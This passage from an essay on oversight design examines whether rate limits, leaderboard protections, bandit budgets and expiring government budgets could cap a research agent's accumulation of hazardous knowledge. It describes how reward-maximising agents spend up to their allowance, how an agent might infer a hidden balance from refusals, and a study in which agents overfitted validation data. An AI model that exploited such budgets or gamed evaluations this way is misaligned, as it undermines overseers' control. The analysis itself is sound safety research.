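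A token bucket stores only a balance and the time of its last update. The server calculates the refill when a request arrives, so no program has to run between requests. For example, a bucket might gain one unit per second, up to a maximum of 60. If its balance was 10 at noon and the next request arrives 20 seconds later, the server adds 20 units, subtracts one for the request, stores the new balance of 29 with the new time, and answers. If the balance is below one after the refill, the server refuses the request.

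After a minute without requests, the counter restarts at zero, the log is empty and the bucket is full. The server then treats a customer who has sent a million requests like one who has never sent any. An overseer could run any of these programs on hazardous knowledge by subtracting an amount based on each finding's hazard instead of one unit per request. The program would work as designed, but a full bucket would show only that the agent had learned nothing hazardous recently.

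### What AI providers count

Anthropic's *Rate limits* and OpenAI's documentation both list per-minute limits on requests and on tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. These tokens are unrelated to those in a token bucket. Both companies also limit how much a customer can spend per month. The table gives the lowest and highest standard limits for paying customers in late 2026, for one model from each company.

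| Provider and model | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Spending per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5, lowest | 4,000 | 2 million in, 400,000 out | $500 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5, highest | 13,000 | 10 million in, 2 million out | $200,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, lowest | 5,000 | 1 million | $500 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, highest | 15,000 | 40 million | $200,000 |

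Anthropic combines two of the rules from the worked example. Its per-minute limits use a token bucket, and its monthly spending cap uses a fixed window. A customer who reaches the cap must ask for a higher one or wait until midnight UTC on the first of the next month.

Rate limits don't measure what the customer has learned. A 500-token answer uses the same allowance whether it contains a recipe or a flaw in power grid software. The limits reflect the provider's costs. Anthropic, for instance, doesn't count input tokens that its servers reread from a cache, and it charges only a fraction of the normal price for them.

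The limits also rise with use. OpenAI automatically moves customers to a higher tier when their total purchases reach $5, $100 and $500, and Anthropic raises limits as an organisation builds up a history. This makes sense for a business that wants reliable customers to buy more, but a knowledge budget that followed the same rule would give the largest allowances to the agents that already knew the most.

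Some details would be worth copying. OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests toward the limit per minute, and an overseer should likewise count failed experiments, since an agent learns from those too. Anthropic has a "ramp limit", which stops a customer's use from rising more than a set step above its recent peak, even if the customer is well below the ordinary limit. A similar rule could slow an agent whose intake of hazardous findings suddenly jumped. OpenAI advises companies that build on its models to consider a hard cap or a manual review for users who exceed their limits. A manual review at least brings in a person who can look at what the user has been doing.

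### Daily caps on a hidden test set

In a machine-learning competition, rate-limited answers do build up into knowledge. The organiser publishes a training set with the correct answers and a test set without them, and teams submit predictions for the test set. On Kaggle, the most widely used platform, a leaderboard shows each team's best score on the public part of the test set. The final ranking depends on the private part, and Kaggle keeps those scores secret until the end. According to *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), Kaggle protects the public leaderboard mainly by limiting how often teams may resubmit, and to some extent by rounding the scores.

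*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains why the scores need protection. A score fairly estimates a model's quality only if the model is independent of the hidden data, and a team breaks that independence when it changes its model because of an earlier score. The team may then overfit, meaning that its public score keeps improving while its model gets no better at handling new data.

Luck alone can produce some of this. Suppose a team submits 100 models that are all right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. On 4,000 hidden examples, chance moves each score by about 0.6 percentage points, and the best of the 100 will typically score about 1.6 points too high. A team that keeps that model has selected it partly for its fit to those 4,000 examples. Scores can reveal much more if the team uses all of them together to design later submissions. In the worst case, Blum and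 Hardt show, the leaderboard's error after k submissions, scored on n hidden examples, is at least of the order of

√(k/n).

This formula depends on the total number of submissions, not the daily cap. A team that makes five submissions a day has 450 scores after 90 days, and at one a day it reaches the same total after 450 days. A daily cap limits the total in a competition only because the competition ends. Researchers use many public benchmarks for years with no closing date, so a cap there slows the accumulation of scores but doesn't limit the total.

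### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt instead limit what each answer reveals. Their algorithm, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. The organiser chooses a step size η, such as 0.01, and the Ladder then treats each submission as follows:

1. It calculates the submission's error rate on the hidden examples.
2. If this is lower than the best published error rate by more than η, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new best.
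3. Otherwise, it repeats the old best.

Suppose the best published error rate is 0.24. A submission that scores 0.236 gets the reply 0.24, so the team can't tell it from a much worse one. A submission that scores 0.228 gets the reply 0.23.

An error rate can't fall below zero, so with steps of 0.01 there can be only about 100 new records, however many submissions arrive. Everything else the team receives is a repeat. The proof counts the information in the answers. To reconstruct all the answers after t submissions, it's enough to list which submissions set records and what the Ladder published for them. This takes at most

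(1/η + 2) × log₂(4t/η)

bits. For η = 0.01, that is about 1,900 bits after 1,000 submissions and about 2,900 after a million. A limited number of bits means a limited number of possible histories, and therefore a limited number of models that the team could have been led to submit. If the hidden set is large enough, it's unlikely to be misleading about any of them.

With a well-chosen step size, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of

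(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n). The table evaluates the three formulas for a million hidden examples but leaves out constant factors, so only the growth from row to row is meaningful.

| Submissions | Ordinary scores, worst case | Ladder, upper bound | Best possible for any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.026 | 0.002 |
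| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.030 | 0.004 |

The guarantee is rather loose for hidden test sets of realistic size. With η = 0.01 and 1,000 submissions, about 260,000 hidden examples are required to guarantee an error within 6 percentage points with 95% confidence. In practice, with only 4,000 hidden examples and a competitor deliberately trying to distort the scores, the Ladder's error stayed small, while an ordinary leaderboard's error grew quickly.

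Honest competitors lose little under the Ladder. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. Only a few places in the top ten changed, and the differences between the two leaderboards were not statistically significant.

### A budget for disclosures instead of questions

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, apply differential privacy to the same problem. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, guards a holdout set, which is hidden data that analysts use to check their conclusions. The analyst can study the training set freely. When the analyst asks for, say, a model's accuracy, Thresholdout compares the accuracy on the training set with the accuracy on the holdout set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training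 figure, which the analyst already had. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout figure with added noise and deducts one from a budget B. When B reaches zero, Thresholdout stops answering for good. (The threshold is noisy too, so that the comparison itself gives away little.)

This is a lifetime cap, but it applies to disclosures and leaves confirmations nearly free. The total privacy loss is at most

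ε = 2B/(σn),

where σ sets the amount of noise and n is the size of the holdout set. With B = 10, σ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the loss is 0.2. The number of questions doesn't appear in this formula at all. It does affect how large the holdout set must be. To answer m questions to within τ, with a probability of failure of at most β, the required size is at most of the order of

[ln(m/β)/τ²] × min{B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

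Because m appears only inside logarithms, the number of permitted questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, while the number of disclosures can grow nearly as fast as the square of that size. If the organiser restored B every month, each refill would add 2B/(σn) to the privacy loss. Fresh holdout data would justify a new budget, as new data does in Sage.

An overseer could use either method if the research agent gets its results through a program the overseer controls, such as a simulation. The program could report only clear improvements, or count surprising results against a total that never refills. But the number of bits an answer reveals doesn't measure how hazardous it is. Learning that a model failed to beat the record is almost useless to a competitor, but a single bit might tell an agent which of two ways of making a toxin works. Even a confirmation, which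 Thresholdout barely counts against its budget, could be the most dangerous answer the agent gets.

### What happened on Kaggle

The worst case seems to be rare among real competitors. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It compared every submission's score on the public part of the test set with its score on the private part. Teams that had overfitted to the public part should have scored higher on it than on the private part.

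They looked most closely at the 34 competitions that Kaggle scored by accuracy. In 29 of these, the average gap was between about −2 and +2 percentage points, split roughly evenly between positive and negative. The other five had larger gaps but also had obvious defects. In one, the organisers hadn't divided the test set at random. In three, the public or private part had about 200 examples or fewer. The data in the fifth came from only seven people.

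Overfitting in practice can be far below the worst case, as it was in one speech recognition contest. The contest's public part had 3,171 examples and received 24,263 submissions, more than seven per example. At that ratio, √(k/n) is above 1, so the theory doesn't rule out any amount of overfitting. Yet the top 10% of submissions scored slightly higher on the private part than on the public part.

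Roelofs and colleagues did find small effects. In another large contest, the top submissions scored about 1 point too high on the public part. Under a stricter statistical test, most of the biggest contests also had more large gaps than chance would produce, especially among the best submissions. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum and doubt that limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable.

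That last doubt goes a little beyond the evidence. Kaggle was already restricting submissions, so the study can't show how much teams would have overfitted without a cap. But many of these contests still drew a very large number of submissions in total, so the limit on submission rate is unlikely to be the main explanation.

### Why ordinary use reveals so little

One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that a researcher who checks only whether the latest model scores well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder. This holds even if the leaderboard shows exact scores, because the researcher doesn't act on the extra digits.

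*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, so a test set can be reused more before its scores become misleading. The 100 independent models in the example above would gain much less from luck if they mostly failed on the same pictures. A meter that counted every submission equally would therefore overstate what the team had learned.

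Incentives probably matter too. Kaggle decides the winner on the private part of the test set, so a team gains nothing by learning the quirks of the public part and would rather ignore them. A research agent, however, has a reason to seek hazardous knowledge if it helps the agent make the discoveries that earn its reward. This difference seems to me the weakest point in any argument from Kaggle to a knowledge budget.

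Recent work with AI agents supports this reading. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus developed models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. In one condition, the agent saw each model's full score on a validation set, which is hidden data for comparing candidates. In another, it received only one bit of feedback, indicating whether the model had beaten the best so far. Agents with one-bit feedback did at least as well as those with full scores.

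The one-bit version also had a lifetime cap of 50 submissions or seven improvements, whichever came first. At the seventh improvement, the agent could have seen any of about 14 million sequences of replies, which is less than 24 bits. With 5,000 validation examples, this guarantees that the measured accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of the true accuracy.

The same agents overfitted when Bertran and colleagues gave them direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never seen.

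The evidence is more mixed for automated tuning, in which a program tries many settings for a model and keeps the best. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found overfitting during tuning, which it calls overtuning, in about 40% of runs.

The Ladder's protection also weakens when models can be ranked in more than one way. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies benchmarks that score models on several criteria and let users choose the weights. Suppose three models are submitted in turn, with error rates on two tasks of 0.1 and 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and 0.9 and 0.1. The third sets no record if both tasks count equally, but if users can choose the weights, each model is the best under some weighting, and each new record reveals more about the hidden data.

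For a fixed number of criteria, the number of test examples needed grows only with log k, where k is the number of submissions, as it does for a single ranking. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the requirement grows with √k. Ignoring constants, a million submissions would then require about 1,000 test examples instead of 14. Allouah and Duchi tried to distort four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. Their entry came first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 95% of trials when the leaderboard revealed every model that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks, compared with 49% when it revealed only new records in the overall score. They leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem.

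A research agent's findings can be valuable in even more ways than a model's scores, so if the overseer reported every result that was the best of its kind, a rule meant to release only a few answers could release most of them.

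## Learning agents with refillable budgets

Unlike a Kaggle team, a research agent may have a reason to use its whole budget. Computer scientists have studied such agents in simplified settings, where every action earns a reward and uses part of a budget. Some results show how much of its budget an agent can leave unspent and still succeed.

### Bandits with knapsacks

A multi-armed bandit is a model of learning by trial and error, named after slot machines. In each round, the agent picks one of several actions, receives a random reward, and learns which actions give the highest rewards on average. In the version called bandits with knapsacks, each action also uses up some of a limited resource, and play ends when the resource runs out. Kumar and Kleinberg (2022), in *Non-monotonic Resource Utilization in the Bandits with Knapsacks Problem*, give the example of a shop that tries different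 prices but has limited stock.

For a research agent, an action would be a type of project and the resource would be its allowance of hazardous knowledge. Elumar, Tekin and Yağan (2025), in *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks*, ran a simulation with three actions plus the option to wait. With labels that suit a research agent, their averages per round are:

| Action | Reward | Allowance used |
|---|---|---|
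| Low-hazard project | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Medium-hazard project | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| High-hazard project | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent knows these averages and has a budget of 500 units for 1,000 rounds. If it always chooses the high-hazard project, it runs out after 625 rounds with a total reward of 500. If it always chooses the low-hazard project, it earns 450 and has 200 units left over. The best plan is to choose the high-hazard project in 400 rounds and the low-hazard one in the other 600. This earns 590 and uses exactly 500 units. (The medium-hazard project drops out because it uses nearly as much allowance as the high-hazard one and pays less.)

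### The shadow price

The shadow price is the extra reward the agent could earn with one more unit of budget. In this example, replacing a low-hazard project with a high-hazard one uses another 0.5 units and adds 0.35 to the reward. One more unit allows two such replacements, so the shadow price is 0.7.

If the shadow price is positive, the best plan uses the whole budget. If the best plan left some unused, the agent could follow the same plan with a slightly smaller budget, so the last bit of budget would add no reward. Since the agent uses its budget for the most rewarding purposes first, any further budget would add no reward either, and the shadow price would be zero. Here, an agent with a budget above 800 units chooses the high-hazard project every round and uses only 800 units, so the shadow price is zero.

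The shadow price also shows what restraint costs the agent. Each action's average reward is at most

0.24 + 0.7 × (allowance used).

The high-hazard and low-hazard projects meet this limit exactly, while the medium-hazard project and waiting fall below it. Adding up 1,000 rounds gives a total reward of at most 240 + 0.7 × (total spending). An agent that spends all 500 units can therefore earn 590, and one that leaves u units unspent can earn at most

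590 − 0.7u.

Researchers judge bandit algorithms by their regret, which is the gap between the best plan's reward and the algorithm's. The formula implies that an algorithm with regret of at most R leaves at most R/0.7 units unspent on average. So an algorithm with low regret has to use nearly all of its budget whenever more budget would be worth something.

In this example, though, rewards keep their full value however late they come, so the agent doesn't rush. It can spread its spending over all 1,000 rounds and reach its limit only at the end.

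### What a refill changes

Elumar and colleagues replace the single total with a limit that rises steadily. After t rounds, the agent may have spent at most 0.5t units. This is a refilling bucket with no maximum size, because unspent allowance never expires.

The best long-run mix is still 40% high-hazard and 60% low-hazard projects. But the amount of allowance a project uses varies from round to round, so a run of bad luck can now bring the agent to its limit at any time. It must then wait, and because it earns nothing while waiting, it has a reason to keep some allowance in reserve. The refill thus creates a small safety margin that a single total doesn't.

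Kumar and Kleinberg work out how large that margin should be in a more general model, which also covers the steady refill. In their model, each action raises or lowers the balance on average. When the balance drops below 1, the agent has to wait until the resource recovers, but play doesn't end. In the example, waiting adds 0.5 units per round, a low-hazard project adds 0.2 (the refill of 0.5 minus the 0.3 it uses), and a high-hazard project subtracts 0.3.

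Their policy for an agent that knows these averages uses a threshold,

a × ln(rounds left),

where a is a constant. In each round, the agent checks its balance:

- Below 1 unit, it waits.
- Between 1 unit and the threshold, it chooses the low-hazard project, so the balance tends to grow.
- Above the threshold, it chooses the high-hazard project and spends.

If the best mix combines a hazardous project with waiting, the agent waits whenever it is below the threshold. If the best single project uses less than the refill provides, the agent chooses it every round and its balance keeps growing. This agent never becomes saturated, and neither does the agent in the worked example that wanted only 0.2 units a day.

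The logarithmic threshold balances two kinds of waste. An agent that spends as soon as it has 1 unit keeps running out and has to wait in a fixed share of rounds, while one with a large reserve seldom runs out but ends with unused allowance. The chance that bad luck exhausts a reserve falls exponentially as the reserve grows, so the reserve only needs to grow with the logarithm of the time left. With a suitable constant, the expected number of forced waits stays below a fixed limit however long the agent runs. The threshold falls to zero as the end approaches because leftover allowance is worthless.

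### How close to the limit the agent stays

The proof requires *a* to be at least 6 divided by the square of the smallest drift. Here the smallest drift is 0.2, so *a* is 150. For an agent that runs for a million rounds, the threshold starts at about 2,070 units. This is far more than the 0.8 units a high-hazard project uses, but only 0.4% of the 500,000 units the agent may use in total.

In the last 500 rounds, the threshold falls faster than the agent can spend, so the agent finishes with roughly 780 units unspent. It would finish with about the same amount after ten million rounds. Kumar and Kleinberg prove in general that the expected leftover doesn't grow with the length of the run, and neither does the regret. If the agent has to learn the averages as it goes, its regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is still very slow. (There is an exception. If the only worthwhile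 project uses exactly what the refill provides, even the best policy has a regret that grows with the square root of the number of rounds.)

Under a refilling budget, a reward-maximising agent keeps enough of its allowance in reserve to protect itself from interruptions. This reserve could also keep the agent within its allowance if the overseer had underestimated a finding's hazard. But it doesn't keep the agent below a fixed danger threshold, because the agent's stock of hazardous knowledge is always the full permitted total minus a nearly constant reserve.

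The simulations by Elumar and colleagues show the same pattern in algorithms that have to learn the averages. They adapted several algorithms designed for a single total by adding a check that makes the agent wait whenever the next action could break the limit. In the larger simulation, with eight actions and 2.5 million rounds, these algorithms' average spending stayed very close to the limit, and most of them had to wait often. Their own algorithm, SUAK, has a spending target slightly below the limit to avoid frequent waiting. It needed very few forced waits and overtook the best of the adapted algorithms after about 1.4 million rounds.

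SUAK's reserve also grows only logarithmically, so its average spending approaches the limit over time. In the three-project example, once the algorithm knows the average costs well, the formula gives a reserve of about 950 of the 250,000 units permitted after 500,000 rounds. These are small programs in a simulated world, and a research agent built on a language model may pursue its reward less exactly. But the result suggests that better training for reward would make an agent spend closer to its allowance.

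### Changing conditions

The results so far assume that average rewards and resource use never change. *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. Its method combines two learning algorithms: one chooses actions to maximise reward minus a penalty for each unit of resource used, and the other adjusts the penalty. The penalty should be high during heavy spending and fall to zero once the balance recovers. As before, the agent waits when it has less than 1 unit.

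When rewards and costs are random with fixed averages, the method's regret after T rounds is on the order of √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000. By the shadow-price argument, the unspent allowance is then at most of the same order, so its share of the total shrinks as the agent runs longer.

The second guarantee covers adversarial conditions, in which an opponent may set the rewards and costs of every round in advance. No algorithm can promise to come close to the best plan here, since the opponent can make early spending look attractive and put the best opportunities later. Apart from a regret term that is again of the order of √T, the method still earns at least a fraction

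(ρ + β)/(1 + β)

of what the best single action would earn without any budget. Here ρ is the starting budget per round, and β is the least that a round of waiting restores. With ρ = 0.1 and no refill, the fraction is 10%. If waiting restores 0.2 units, it rises to 25%.

The fraction comes from a simple plan. With these numbers, the agent could choose the best action in a quarter of the rounds and wait in the rest. An action uses at most 1 unit and waiting restores 0.2, so the plan uses at most 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.1 units per round, which is the whole starting budget. The guarantee for unpredictable conditions therefore also assumes an agent that is willing to use up its budget. Neither guarantee ensures that any allowance will be left over, because the method is meant to earn as much as the budget permits.

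### What the refill restores

In one application by Bernasconi and colleagues, a shopkeeper decides each day whether to open the shop or travel to a supplier for more goods. The trip takes a day and may cost money, but it restocks the shop. Kumar and Kleinberg describe a seller who receives shipments, and Elumar and colleagues describe a satellite whose solar panels recharge its battery. In each case, the refill undoes the earlier use, so a battery charged to 80% works the same however much energy the satellite has used before.

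A clinical trial, another example from Elumar and colleagues, is closer to the overseer's problem because its budget limits side effects, which a refill doesn't undo. The trial recruits participants at a steady rate, gives each at most one drug, and limits the average harm per participant. The total harm can grow as long as the trial continues, but it falls on different people, because each refill comes from a new participant who has no side effects yet.

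A research agent's monthly refill reflects only the calendar date, not a restored resource or a new participant. The equations still apply because they depend only on the balance, so the recommended spending is the same as if the refill were a shipment.

### Discounted limits make late hazards cheap

In a bandit problem, an action doesn't affect which actions will be available later. Reinforcement learning covers richer problems, in which each action also changes the agent's situation, as when a robot moves through a room. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its reward subject to a limit on some cost, such as time spent in a dangerous area. A common form of the limit is

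l_0 + γl_1 + γ²l_2 + … ≤ d,

where l_t is the cost at step t, d is the safety budget, and γ is a discount factor, often slightly below 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite for an agent that never stops, which is convenient in proofs.

It also makes late costs count for almost nothing. The table shows how much a cost counts at each step if γ is 0.99, and how large a single cost could be at that step if the agent had a budget of 10 and had incurred no earlier costs.

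| Step | Weight of a cost of 1 | Largest permitted cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 27 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 1,522 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | About 232,000 |

Steady spending can also continue forever, as under the decaying account. But the discounted limit gives a late cost a small weight from the start, whereas the decaying account gives each new cost its full weight at first and so would never permit 1,522 units at once.

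Whether an agent would wait for later steps, when costs count for less, depends on how it discounts rewards. If it discounts rewards by the same factor as costs, a project at step 500 is worth only 0.7% as much to it as one at step 0, so it gains nothing by postponing. If it discounts rewards less than costs, it benefits from postponing hazardous projects. Setting the factor to 1 for costs avoids the problem, as it does with the decaying account.

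### Agents that can see their balance

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget to what the agent observes. If z is the balance before a step, the balance after it is

(z − cost)/γ.

With γ at 0.99, an unspent balance grows by about 1% per step and doubles every 69 steps. In their experiments, Sootla and colleagues set γ to 1 for their own method, so the balance could only fall. Once the balance drops below zero, the agent receives a large fixed penalty at every step instead of its normal score.

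They compared this with two standard approaches that limit only the average cost over many runs. The Lagrangian method penalises costs, and the penalty rises when the average is above the limit and falls when it is below, which pushes the average toward the limit from both sides. Constrained policy optimisation checks the limit each time it updates the agent's behaviour.

A limit on average use can hide large violations. In one task, the agent had to balance a double pendulum, and the best ways of doing so also used more of the budget. Both standard approaches produced agents that prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so the average was acceptable but individual runs went far over budget. Similarly, if an overseer allowed a group of research agents an average of 10 units each, half could use 20 and the other half none.

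Sootla and colleagues trained each kind of agent five times and tested every trained agent on 100 runs. In a simpler task, swinging up a single pendulum with a budget of 30, their agents stayed within the budget on every run, while the standard approaches exceeded it on some runs. In the most complicated task, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard, their agents exceeded the budget on a few runs, and the standard approaches did so regularly.

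In a further test directly relevant to saturation, they trained some agents with the usual penalty but hid the remaining balance. On the double pendulum, these agents had no measure of how close they were to the penalty, so they stayed well away from it and left part of the budget unused. Agents that could see the balance used more of the budget and did the task much better. Hiding the balance made little difference on the single pendulum, where every run began from nearly the same position and the agent's situation already indicated roughly how much it had spent.

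An overseer could try the same with a research agent by concealing how much allowance is left and penalising any overspending. The penalty is necessary because, if the overseer merely refuses projects once the allowance is gone, an agent that can't see its balance loses nothing by continuing until the first refusal. A capable agent might work out its balance from past refusals or a known refill date.

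Agents also adjust when the budget changes. Some agents trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well on budgets of 40 and 80 as agents trained for those amounts, although they overspent in a few runs. Agents trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within their limits more reliably. Sootla and colleagues didn't refill a budget during a run, but an agent that has learned to match its behaviour to its balance would probably spend more after a refill.

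*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) applies balance tracking to agents that run indefinitely and maximise their average reward per step. A limit on such an agent's average cost per step would restrict only the rate at which cost accumulates, not the total.

### Budgets that rise during training

The agents in *Sauté RL* could still exceed their budgets while learning. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, address this with a method called Simmer, which starts training with a strict budget and loosens it in steps. They had noticed that agents with smaller budgets caused smaller bursts of costs early in training. They attribute this to agents quickly learning to avoid extremely unsafe actions even when their budgets are small.

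The simplest version follows a fixed schedule. A second version uses a PI controller, a standard engineering device that corrects for both the current error and the sum of recent errors. The controller raises the agent's budget if the agent uses much less than the scheduled amount, and lowers it if the agent uses more. A third version learns by trial and error when to raise or lower the budget.

In the pendulum task, the two adjustable versions kept violations low after an initial burst. For six harder tasks with simulated robots, Sootla and colleagues used a fixed schedule that raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. The scheduled agents performed about as well as agents trained by the same algorithm without a schedule, and generally had lower safety costs during training. They needed more training because they in effect learned a series of behaviours, one for each budget.

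Simmer's schedule increases the allowance instead of shrinking it, and it suits a different purpose. Each training run begins with the robot back at its starting point, and earlier runs don't count against the budget. The budget therefore limits what happens in one run but not the total over all runs, and the total is what matters for a research agent.

The initial burst is an even larger obstacle. Sootla and colleagues consider it unavoidable for an agent that starts without a model of its surroundings, because the agent has to visit unsafe places to learn that they are unsafe. A robot can do this harmlessly in simulation, but a research agent that found the danger threshold by crossing it would already have the capability the budget was meant to withhold. An overseer could train an agent this way only on harmless substitutes for the hazardous material, and would then have to hope that the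 agent's restraint carried over to the real material.

### Keeping an agent below its limit

An agent stops short of its limit if further spending earns it nothing, or if spending costs it something besides allowance.

Diminishing reward can bring about the first condition, but only if further use stops being worthwhile before the agent reaches its allowance. Suppose an agent that uses x units in a day earns 2x − x². Its marginal reward starts at 2 per unit and falls to zero at 1 unit a day. If the allowance is a third of a unit a day, as in the worked example, the marginal reward at the limit is still 4/3 per unit, so the agent uses the whole allowance every day. It would leave some unspent only if the allowance exceeded 1 unit a day.

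The overseer can cap the reward so that it runs out sooner. If the three-project agent earned nothing beyond an average of 0.45 per round, it could reach the cap with the low-hazard project alone, using only 60% of the allowance. But it could also reach the cap by alternating suitably between high-hazard projects and waiting, which would use 90%. The cap therefore removes the agent's reason to use more of the allowance but doesn't give it a reason to use less.

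An agent that is unsure how much budget its projects will use stays further below its limit if overspending brings a penalty or a forced wait. In the three-project example, while SUAK is still unsure of the projects' average use, its formula can require a reserve up to seven times as large as it needs later, about 6,600 units instead of 950 after 500,000 rounds. The reserve shrinks as the algorithm learns, and it matters more when the allowance is small. If every project might use up to 1 unit and the overseer refuses any project that could break the limit, an agent with 10 units a month may have to leave nearly a tenth of them unspent, whereas an agent with 1,000 units would leave at most a thousandth.

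A charge on every unit is more reliable because it works even when the agent knows all the costs. Suppose the overseer subtracts a fixed amount from the agent's reward for each unit of allowance it uses. The three-project agent, still limited to an average of 0.5 units per round, then behaves as follows:

| Charge per unit | Best plan | Allowance used per round | Research reward per round, before the charge |
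|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 40% high-hazard, 60% low-hazard | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| Between 0.7 and 1.5 | Low-hazard only | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Above 1.5 | Wait | 0 | 0 |

A charge below the shadow price of 0.7 changes nothing, because the agent still gains by using its last unit. With a charge just above 0.7, the agent spends 40% less and no longer approaches the limit, but it loses about a quarter of its research reward. Above 1.5, it stops doing research. An overseer who doesn't know how much the agent gains from each project could easily set the charge too low to have any effect or so high that the agent stops doing research.

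The overseer could also penalize the agent only for using the last part of its allowance, for example the last fifth. If the penalty is high enough, the agent treats the first four-fifths as its limit and keeps the rest for surprises. But if the allowance refills, the agent's stock still keeps growing, as it did in the worked example for the agent that wanted only a little.

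## Allowances that expire: year-end government spending

Many government departments, unlike the bandit algorithms with a steady refill, can't keep unused allowance indefinitely. They receive money for one fiscal year and lose whatever they haven't spent by the last day, as under a fixed window without rollover. Economists have measured how officials respond to that deadline.

In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), Liebman and Mahoney found that US federal procurement spending (purchases of goods and services from outside suppliers) in the last week of the fiscal year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. The American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Use it or lose it* (2017), puts the last month's share of the year's spending at 16.5%, with more than half of that, 8.7%, in the last week. If spending were even, the last month's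 share would be about 8.3% and the last week's about 1.9%.

The study also compared official quality scores for information-technology projects. The odds of a lower score were at least 2.3 times as high for projects that began in the last week of the year. Projects with one of the two lowest scores accounted for about 26% of spending on those last-week projects, compared with 3% of spending on projects from the rest of the year.

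Fichtner and Albanese (2018), in *Year-End Spending and Government Waste*, reviewed earlier research and public US data and found no obvious sign that year-end spending was of worse quality. They add that better data or other methods might settle the question. The year-end rush is well documented, but the evidence of poorer quality is strongest for information technology.

### Saving for an emergency that doesn't come

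Liebman and Mahoney explain the year-end rush by uncertainty. At the start of the year, an agency doesn't know what it will need by the end, so it holds some money in reserve. If no emergency comes, the agency spends the reserve on projects it had earlier passed over, because the money is about to expire.

Suppose an agency has $140 million for the year, and its most useful work takes $10 million a month, or $120 million in all. That leaves $20 million, which has three possible uses (the numbers are invented):

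- Secondary projects, planned carefully from the start of the year, would bring $1.50 of public benefit per dollar, or $30 million.
- An emergency would take the whole $20 million, and dealing with it would bring $5 per dollar, or $100 million.
- Projects rushed through in the last month would bring 50 cents per dollar, or $10 million.

If p is the probability of an emergency, the agency does better by holding the money back when

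100p + 10(1 − p) > 30,

which is true for any p above about 22%. In a year without an emergency, it then spends $30 million in the last month, three times the usual amount, and the final $20 million brings only half of what it costs. The agency still goes ahead, because from its point of view the alternative is to get nothing. So an agency can plan sensibly all year and still end with a burst of poor projects.

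With rollover, the agency keeps the $20 million as the next year's reserve and can put the new $20 million into secondary projects, which gains $30 million of benefit instead of $10 million. But total spending hardly changes, because the agency has to build the reserve only once. Over ten years without an emergency, it spends $1,380 million with rollover and $1,400 million without it.

### Does rollover end the rush?

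The US Justice Department has special authority to roll over some of its revenue. According to the American Economic Association, it is also the only department whose project quality does not drop at the end of the year. This matches the model's prediction, but the department may differ from the others in many ways besides its rollover authority. The comparison also covers only project quality, not total spending.

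Britain tried rollover across the whole government, with less success. From April 1999, a scheme called End Year Flexibility let departments carry unspent money forward (Hansard, 2002). In *Putting It Off for Later*, Baumann (2019) uses UK data to argue against the precautionary explanation, and his summary of the same title says that introducing rollover didn't seem to change the year-end peaks. An earlier version of the paper (Baumann, 2015) reports that capital spending in the last month of the year was about 1.91 times the monthly average for the UK government and 3.06 times for Northern Ireland's.

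Baumann has two further objections to the idea that departments save because they are uncertain about their needs. Among Northern Ireland's departments from 2008 to 2013, those with the most predictable needs had the largest year-end spending peaks, although the idea implies that those with the least predictable needs would save the most and have the largest peaks. Uncertainty also could not explain the amounts held back unless departments' needs were many times harder to predict than inflation or unemployment, which he considers unrealistic.

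He suggests procrastination instead. Spending money well takes effort, so officials put it off. They then hurry at the end of the year because their managers judge them partly on whether they have used their budgets. On this account, rollover doesn't help, because managers still judge officials each year even if the money no longer expires.

The British scheme was a poor test of rollover, however, because departments couldn't rely on it. According to a briefing from the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, unspent money rolled forward automatically, but departments needed the Treasury's agreement to spend it and weren't supposed to assume they would get that agreement. A UK government paper on spending in 2009–10 describes the accumulated savings as purely notional.

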